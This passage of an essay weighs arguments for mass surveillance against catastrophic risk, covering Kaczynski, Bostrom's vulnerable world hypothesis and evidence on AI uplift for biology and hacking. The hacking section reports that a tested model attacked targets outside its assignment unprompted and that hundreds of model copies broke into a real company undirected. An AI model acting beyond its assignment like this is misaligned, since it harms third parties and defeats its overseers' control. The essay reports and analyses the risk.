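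Moen also questions Kaczynski's belief that industrial society can end only in extinction or in a comfortable servitude like that of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Kaczynski offers no argument that these are the only possibilities, and he claims elsewhere that no society can predict its own behaviour for long. His partial answer is that a broad trend can be predictable when the details are not. In the October 2004 letter, he argues that nobody could have known which band of hunters would be the first to cross from Siberia to America, but with a land bridge and good land on the other side, some band was bound to do it eventually. This example shows that some outcomes are inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that a loss of all freedom is one of them.

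The revolution would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. Kaczynski thought that groups which restrain their use of technology lose out to groups which don't, so any country that kept its industry would have an advantage over the rest. Moen adds that to stop anyone from rebuilding, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn advanced libraries and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would target people for what they knew how to do, whatever those people intended. Kaczynski hated background checks, but his own remedy would probably require much harsher measures, justified in the same way by what people are capable of doing. He might answer that nobody would need to police the survivors, because he expected technology to settle at some level without enforcement after the collapse. But then people might rebuild advanced technology,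 and rules such as background checks would presumably return too.

Kelly's simpler objection is that a collapse would kill billions of people, mostly in cities, once food ran out and disease spread. In a prison interview that Kelly quotes, Kaczynski himself says that anyone who works for the collapse of the system is in effect killing a lot of people, because modern farming depends on fuel, spare parts, pesticide and fertilizer. Defenders of monitoring want to prevent this kind of devastation.

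His earlier proposal to end research funding was far less brutal, but it would have left in place existing technology such as cars, guns and nuclear weapons, along with most of the rules that govern it.

### The same conditional as Bostrom's

Kaczynski and Bostrom start from roughly the same conditional. If technology keeps advancing (T), society will face either much tighter control over people (C) or disaster (D):

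If T, then C or D.

Someone who expects technology to keep advancing and wants to avoid disaster has to accept tighter control, a possibility Bostrom explores. Kaczynski finds both control and disaster intolerable, so he concludes that technology must not advance. Both inferences are valid if advancing technology leads to either tight control or disaster. Choosing between them depends on how bad the control would be and whether anyone could stop technology from advancing without sacrificing too much. One could also reject the premise, for example by arguing that better defences would make it possible to avoid both tight control and disaster.

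Kaczynski was predicting what societies will do, while Bostrom's hypothesis concerns what they would need to do to survive. A society might adopt controls it doesn't need, or fail to adopt the ones that would save it. If Kaczynski was right that well-meaning officials keep adding controls and the public keeps getting used to them, Bostrom has less reason to fear that governments will refuse to act. But the fact that a government has introduced monitoring and most people accept it would then be weak evidence that it was needed. Defenders of a particular scheme would have to show separately that it could stop the attacks they fear.

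## What would universal surveillance have to do?

A scheme that stopped nearly every attack would probably have to watch nearly everyone, and Bostrom's 2019 paper describes how that might work. Bostrom was considering a weapon that nobody has invented yet, so his argument for camera surveillance starts with an imaginary history.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, because technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

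In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb had turned out to need only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but he can't persuade many physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the students it expels try to guess the reason, and some guess right. Scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own. After explosions have ruined a few cities, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario.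 In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make sheet glass and electricity.

### The exact claim

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a smaller disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic controls.

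The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

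Even well-run states count as semi-anarchic at the level of individuals, since people still commit murder in all of them.

Bostrom's definition of a vulnerable world includes weak policing and weak global governance, so the remedy is partly built into his hypothesis. The open factual question is whether any technology we could invent would devastate a world like ours. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, so someone who expects defences always to arrive in time should deny that the world is vulnerable.

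### Why only one danger calls for watching individuals

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization by default:

- In "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so simple that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out.
- In "safe first strike", powerful states gain by attacking. If missile submarines had been easy to find during the Cold War, for example, whichever superpower struck first might have escaped retaliation.
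- In "worse global warming", a great many people each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the total is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a climate that warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3.
- In "surprising strangelets", well-meaning people try something that looks worth the risk, and they are wrong. A physics experiment might, for instance, start a reaction that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

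Watching individuals is central only to the danger of easy nukes. If states gain by striking first, presidents and generals are the ones who need restraining, and a government that sees everything its citizens do can still attack its neighbour. Bostrom suspects that stronger control at home might make such wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a government can penalize polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. In a scientific accident, nobody has a malicious plan for the police to discover. Bostrom accepts that surveillance might also help against a new way of organizing crime or mob violence that spread faster than states could suppress it.

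A weapon anyone can use may still fall short of the threshold. Bostrom considers a five-person team of semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in a world where that was possible. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. The police would have a year to notice the team in both cases, but missing even one team making the germ could lead to billions of deaths.

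### Why not ban the technology or change people?

Bostrom writes that a society could in principle protect itself by restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, or effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help but would not be enough.

Stopping all technological development would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours dropping particular lines of research. Using lasers to enrich uranium, for instance, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make bombs easier to build. More generally, he wants societies to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gives societies more time, but it isn't a lasting solution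 if attacking remains easier than defending however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives has little effect unless it reaches almost everyone. Suppose a new weapon could kill anywhere from one million people to all eight billion, with each of the roughly 13 doublings in that range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would halve the deaths, but it would prevent devastation only if the weapon fell within the one doubling where the original number of attackers is enough to cause it and half as many is not. The chance of that is about 1 in 13, or 8%, which fits Bostrom's figure of 5% or 10%. Screening motives could help more in the first few years, while only the staff of certain laboratories can use the weapon.

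Bostrom thinks the world would need both of the two remaining options, policing and global governance, against the worst weapons. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The surveillance would therefore have to cover countries whose voters had rejected it. He notes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower became able to impose the system on the rest.

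### The High-tech Panopticon

Bentham, the philosopher from whom Mill borrowed the idea behind his poison register, also designed a prison called the panopticon, in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Bostrom calls his own illustration of intensive surveillance the "High-tech Panopticon". It would work like this:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
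2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects.
3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
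5. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty.

Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation needed them. Other people and programs would watch the officers. Encryption would not protect anyone, since the tag would capture whatever people typed and read. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous version of the feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating. Bostrom says he deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be applied.

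He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. When he wrote, that was slightly over 1% at market exchange rates and under 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. For today's population, the total would be about $1.2 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would look affordable, and he doesn't break it down. He expects cameras, data storage and automated video analysis to keep getting cheaper. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

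The cost of the officers may matter more than that of the cameras. If the software flags each wearer once a year, and an officer who works 1,800 hours a year spends ten minutes on each alert, the world would need about 770,000 officers. If it flags each wearer once a week, the world would need 40 million. At an invented cost of $20,000 per officer, they would use up about $96 of the $140. About 40 of them would also belong to the apocalyptic residual, if one person in a million does.

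The system would also have to stop nearly every attempt. If it missed even 1% of about 8,000 attackers worldwide, 80 cities would be destroyed. Bostrom thinks states could already protect against a considerable part of the range of easy weapons by using existing technology to the fullest. That is plausible for a weapon that five people would need a year to build. But someone who could assemble a bomb from glass, metal and a battery in a minute would complete it before the drone arrived.

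The software would also need a description of what to detect. In the easy nukes scenario, it would have to recognize a particular arrangement of household objects, and an officer who reviewed an alert would soon learn the arrangement. With 40 million officers, the monitoring system could spread knowledge of how to build the bomb. The designers might let the software act without showing anyone the reason, but they would then lose the human check that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

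### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Newspapers have sometimes reported the panopticon as a proposal. After Bostrom's TED talk in April 2019, for example, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019) that he had argued for mass surveillance. Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identified two weaknesses in the present world order and described what a general ability to survive a black ball would require. He also conceded that mass surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides".

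The paper supports most of this. In it, Bostrom warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. A world government with a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

He also calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer "a considerable reason" for bringing them about, and says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves that probability open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't claim that the reason is strong enough to justify mass surveillance.

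Bostrom claims that only surveillance and global governance would give a society "general" protection, meaning protection against most of the dangerous inventions it can't foresee. A society might survive a particular invention by other means, such as controlling a scarce ingredient or using a vaccine.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

In *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2012) argue that human moral psychology has not kept up with technology. People evolved in small groups where they could affect only their immediate surroundings, and they now have the means to destroy life on Earth. Persson and Savulescu think people will have to give up some liberty and privacy, but their main remedy is to improve human motives, if necessary by genetic or other biological means, which they call moral bioenhancement.

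Persson and Savulescu's case depends on the claim that causing harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, while few drivers will have the chance to save as many, because a rescuer needs to come across people who are already in danger. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card. Killing someone takes away all the good in the rest of her life, but saving her once doesn't secure that good, because many other things also have to go right.

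The philosopher John Harris rejected the claim as "manifestly absurd". According to Persson and Savulescu, he argued that a vaccine can permanently prevent a disease that would have killed millions, and that if a madman can destroy the world by setting off a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescuer saves the world only from that madman, and another may appear tomorrow. On vaccines, they say that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century and took ten years of worldwide effort to eradicate, whereas a coordinated release of the virus at major airports could kill as many much faster.

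Persson and Savulescu are right about what one person can do at a given moment. But very few drivers want to plough into a crowd, and society survives the ones who do. The case for surveillance depends on whether the few people who want to do enormous harm can defeat everyone working to prevent it, and the car example doesn't settle that. In the smallpox example, the attackers would need a virus from guarded stores in Russia or the United States and teams at every major airport. Persson and Savulescu also mention Ebola, for which the only vaccine they knew of had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019, regulators approved a vaccine against the deadliest form of Ebola that people can take before exposure.

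### Is there a right to privacy?

Persson and Savulescu argue in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* that people have no moral right to privacy, which would remove one obstacle to surveillance. They define such a right narrowly, as a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you. People may still violate your rights by how they acquire those beliefs, such as by breaking into your house, or by how they use them. Persson and Savulescu argue that an all-knowing God could be morally perfect, which would be impossible if knowing people's secrets were itself wrong.

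The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz objected that the law forbids stalking. Persson and Savulescu answer that nobody has a moral right not to be followed for a minute, and that it would be odd if people gained such a right by being followed for longer. They think the state may still grant a legal right not to be followed, because somebody who follows another person for a long time is probably planning something that person wouldn't agree to. Similarly, they say, owning a weapon wrongs nobody, but the state may restrict ownership because some owners will misuse their weapons.

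But a freedom tag follows its wearer all day, for life, and the state collects the information to use it. By Persson and Savulescu's own reasoning, a legal right could forbid this kind of watching. They could reply that legal rights depend on the common good, and that preventing mass murder serves it better. Denying a moral right to privacy makes surveillance easier to justify, but whether it is worth having would again depend on how likely the murders are and how well the system would prevent them.

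Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, go further with the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify the loss. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything that makes it impossible to choose to be good could count as a moral enhancement. Robert Sparrow, another critic, argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the machine could make people unfree even if it blocked only immoral choices, because they would live under somebody else's power. He doesn't rule out that this loss of freedom could be worth it, but he expects any real technology for shaping behaviour to do more harm than good.

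Bostrom's point that a few people would be enough to cause the disaster also counts against moral bioenhancement as a defence against lone attackers. If the treatment is voluntary, those who want to commit mass murder are presumably the least likely to take it. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, an article in *Bioethics*, argues that the treatment could even make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous. Bostrom does see a possible indirect benefit, because slightly kinder people might build a more cooperative society that would more easily agree on other protections.

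### Could surveillance create more attackers?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who has written a reply to Bostrom, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He named the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance that slides into totalitarian rule could produce some of the attackers it is meant to catch.

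A fictional character is weak evidence about how many real attackers repression creates, but we can calculate how many would matter. If a system stops a share q of attacks and multiplies the number of attempts by m, the number of successful attacks is multiplied by m × (1 − q). A system that stops half of all attacks doesn't reduce the number that succeed if it also doubles the number of attempts. One that stops 99.9% still cuts successful attacks by 99% even if attempts rise tenfold. So Ćirković's objection is strongest against partial surveillance, which is the only kind a state could have while it was building the full system.

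Ćirković also rejects the idea that inventions come out of the urn at random. He wants researchers to map which possible technologies lead to which, so that societies can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car because he knows what the parts do, but the mechanic works on cars that already exist. A good map would also show an attacker where to look, a problem much like Szilard's dilemma about explaining his secret. A rough map could still help a funding body decide which research to avoid, and Ćirković is right that looking for dangers before they arrive makes sense.

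### Should anyone build it in advance?

If surviving a new weapon would require universal surveillance, states would have a reason to build the system in advance. That reason is weaker if the weapon is unlikely, if there would be time to build the system later, or if having it is dangerous in itself. By comparison, it makes sense for a town to buy a fire engine before there is a fire, because fires are common, fire engines are known to work, and nobody is likely to use one to seize power.

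Bostrom mainly argues that there might not be enough time to build a reliable system once a danger appears. Building one would take many years, while a blogger might explain tomorrow how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. The warning could be as short as hours or days. He also doesn't trust governments to act just because a danger is obvious. People understood the threat of nuclear war during the Cold War, yet after decades of effort the superpowers had achieved only limited disarmament.

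Bostrom suggests that states could, at least in theory, develop the equipment in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a future government could simply switch on. One possible safeguard is to require several independent bodies to give permission before the system operates, and to show officials only the information they need. Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in a calm period might prevent a worse one. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If tags were available, the state could make suspects wear them instead of imprisoning them. But a government in a panic might take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

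Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a weapon appears that only a surveillance system built in advance could stop, and that the system would work half the time. The system would then lower the yearly chance of devastation by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If a permanent tyranny would be as bad as devastation, the system is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of such a tyranny by less than that, even before counting its cost. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones accurately enough to say which risk is larger.

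The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar doubt in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of the paper. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that policy built around unlikely disasters will suffer in the same way. Some extreme scenarios are arguments for more government and others for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He accepts Bostrom's search for overlooked benefits of stronger governance, but wants people to look just as hard for overlooked dangers. He also suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example.

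Hanson also doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Sandberg, who compared how deadly weapons are for their price and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb are about equal. Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

The lack of a trend is evidence against claims that individuals are already growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because a black ball could be a sudden discovery with no trend leading up to it. But without a trend, the probability of such a discovery is hard to estimate, and the strength of his case for surveillance depends on that probability.

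A system built before the weapon exists would also be incomplete. States could install the cameras and train the officers, but nobody could yet program the software to recognize preparations for using the weapon. Bostrom could answer that updating software takes days, while installing billions of cameras takes years. That answer is fair if somebody in authority understands the new weapon before an attacker uses it. If the authorities learn about it from the first attack, the system can only help prevent a second, which is too late if the weapon is a germ that kills billions from a single release.

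Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking biological equipment, protecting whistleblowers, improving air filtration and detecting disease outbreaks sooner. He warns that these cover only some of the possible dangers and might not work for long. But better outbreak detection and cleaner air would help against ordinary diseases even if no possible technology would destroy civilization by default.

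## Can one person cause a catastrophe, and how much does AI add?

Some of the deadliest acts by one person in recent decades needed no new weapon. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew his airliner into a mountain and killed the 149 other people on board. To kill a million people, a lone attacker would have to kill more than 5,000 times as many as either of them did, and even that is far below the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom counts as devastation. Most people who think an individual could kill on such a scale have biology in mind because, as Joy pointed out, germs copy themselves.

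### Anthrax and Aum Shinrikyo

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The government's summary of the case, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010), traces the spores to a batch that Ivins had created and maintained. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from, and no court tested the rest of the case.

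If the FBI is right that Ivins acted alone, one person can make a biological weapon without accomplices. Ivins didn't need money because the army supplied his laboratory, and he had decades of practice. He also held a security clearance, so he belonged to a small group the state had already checked. It's hard to say how many people he could have killed. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and the earliest letters told whoever opened them to take penicillin, which suggests the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

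The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was trying to cause a catastrophe. It had thousands of members, a lot of money and several years to work on biological weapons before it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The biological programme is not known to have killed anyone. To find out why, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought the cult's members had lacked experience. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

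Researchers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Aum had money but couldn't buy enough of this skill, while Ivins had the skill and the use of his employer's money. Two cases can't establish a rule, although NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that there are so few cases that Aum is important evidence. Both fit a pattern in which skill is scarcer than money. That is the main reason to worry about AI here, because a system that gives expert advice to anyone might supply the skill Aum couldn't buy.

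### A trial with 153 beginners

Until recently, the few laboratory tests of this had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the main steps of making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants received no training in laboratory techniques and had to work out which of the materials in stock they needed, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

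Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about a third of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed. But they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and in the cell-growing task the heaviest users of AI did no better than the lightest.

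One organiser, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The organiser warns that the trial covers only one kind of threat and may understate what AI can do, because people take time to learn to use a new model well. The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants had a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks and use a newer model.

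A newer model might make a considerable difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. In the original count, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials and only 12 had finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had actually gone on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, so clumsy laboratory work was less of a problem than it had seemed, and the models' frequent bad advice was more of one. (The 29 may also have been the more able participants, so the rest might have done worse even with good advice.)

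They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial using them.

### Tests on paper

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer problems related to biosecurity. Those who could use AI, again mostly models from 2025, were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, though the experts had at most half an hour for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

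Zhang and colleagues' comparison group had search engines, so their result is hard to reconcile with the view of early sceptics, who doubted that a chatbot could tell anyone much that a search engine couldn't. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts those doubts. The result is still compatible with the laboratory trial, because someone can get excellent answers about an experiment and still ruin it, or fail to notice a wrong answer.

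Much of the evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the reports their developers publish about them. Anthropic found no evidence in 2024 that its model Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later test, people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those using Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates also planned much better with AI, scoring 0.64 out of 1 compared with 0.37 without it. It also reported that even the best plans were not fully workable.

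Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons from help with novel ones. Someone with a basic scientific education might be able to make a known weapon with enough help, and since testing Claude 4 the company has said it can't confidently rule out that its models could give such help. A novel weapon could do far more damage, but making one would probably take a team of experts. Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

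Anthropic reported all these findings itself. It also designed the tests and set the thresholds, and it has commercial reasons to make its models look both powerful and safe. Outside testing mostly measures knowledge. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they scored above all the human experts on its knowledge tests. Their results on longer tasks that they carried out by themselves were strong but less conclusive.

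If the system cards are right, the people AI makes most dangerous may be those who already have skill and resources. That fits Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which an attack has many hard stages. It also fits a New York Times analysis, summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr, which reports that recent suspicious requests to Anthropic's models about pathogens appear to have come from state laboratories. This evidence supports monitoring laboratories more than it supports monitoring every student who uses a chatbot.

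### Breaking into computers

AI's effect is easier to see in hacking, because the whole attack takes place on computers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. In the framework's 2025 edition, this meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI has restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

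The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated attacks. The Next Web reported in September 2026 on one test of an early version of OpenAI's Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, through software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

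A model that can break into a cyber range, which is a simulated network, can't necessarily break into a bank. The builders of a range have to include weaknesses that an attacker can find. Usually nobody is on duty to notice the intrusion, cut off the attacker's access and repair the flaw. A model can therefore often carry on after setting off an alarm, while a criminal who sets one off in a real network may lose months of work or help the police find him.

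But in July 2026, OpenAI's models also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. About 700 copies of the models took part, and no human directed the attack. The gap between simulations and real networks is evidently smaller than a sceptic might have expected, though few individuals could run hundreds of copies of a leading developer's best models with the safeguards off.

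Cyberattacks also do a different kind of harm, much of which can be reversed, unlike a death. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed anyone. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, and NotPetya cost companies around $10 billion by the usual estimate. Western governments blamed North Korea for the first and Russia for the second. Both programs spread by themselves, as a virus does, but engineers could disconnect computers, repair the flaw and restore files from backups. An attack that kept the electricity off for weeks in winter could kill many people, but the attacker would have to keep defeating the engineers as they worked to restore power.

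Even with AI, hacking mostly supports Wittes and Blum's claim that anyone can threaten anyone, but step 1 needs a stronger claim. Because hacking can be profitable, AI may greatly increase the number of people who try it, and that increase could justify restricting the tools.

### The case for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people exaggerate the danger from engineered diseases. He is mainly answering writers in the effective altruism movement, some of whom estimate a chance of between 1% and 3.3% that biology will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something equally final) by 2100. Because Thorstad found it hard to get them to tell him exactly what the threat was, he begins with the reasons many specialists in biosecurity and public health are sceptical. He then examines the best-known estimates one by one and argues that they are too weak to overcome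 those doubts.

Thorstad is right to put the burden of proof on defenders of monitoring, because they are asking the public to give up a good deal of privacy, and the public can't check a danger that nobody will describe. This is true even though people who have a particular weapon in mind have a good reason to keep quiet, as Szilard did in Bostrom's story. Thorstad's claim about what most experts believe is less secure, since he draws on only a handful of sources. Most of his argument also concerns extinction, which is a very high bar. A disease that killed one person in six would devastate civilization by Bostrom's definition without causing extinction.

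The record of past forecasts supports the sceptics. In 2008 an official US commission warned that, unless governments acted quickly, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. No attack on the scale it feared took place. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera asked biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience why such attacks are so rare. They gave nine reasons, and she came away thinking that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI might not make this much easier in the near future.

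Even with perfect advice, an attacker still needs materials, equipment, practice and a place to work unnoticed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that research at the time needed more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and better experiments to test them. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said in 2026 that models like Claude had so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk, though he thought models built specifically for biology might change that. Violent groups that already use AI may find more familiar weapons good enough. The Irish Times reports that researchers at the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots to help with combat operations and explosives.

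### Does the trend matter more than the level?

Defenders of early controls can accept nearly all of this and still reply that AI is improving quickly, while laws and safeguards take years to develop. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial. If the authorities wait for proof that beginners can make a dangerous virus, they may not get it until a beginner causes an epidemic.

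Some of them also think that the sceptics overrate practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks and how to follow a whole procedure within weeks or months, and that only expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment has failed for an undocumented reason, takes years. They claim that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

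That last figure also supports the sceptics' case. If basic laboratory skills were the main barrier, hundreds of thousands of people would already be past it, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Either almost none of these people want to do harm, or the harder skills and the materials matter more than Jia and colleagues suggest. If almost none of them want to do harm, teaching the same skills to millions more people might still be dangerous, because they would not have spent years in a university among supervisors and colleagues.

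AI models are getting better at biology. Programs that design new proteins or genomes have generally needed an expert to run them, but RAND, a research organisation, thinks AI agents may reduce that need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can now design proteins without the specialised programs, and that proteins based on some of the designs showed signs of attaching to their targets in laboratory tests. This is a company's account of its own models, and attaching to a target is useful in medicine but far from enough to make a protein a weapon. Still, the results suggest that the advantage of specialist training is shrinking at the design stage.

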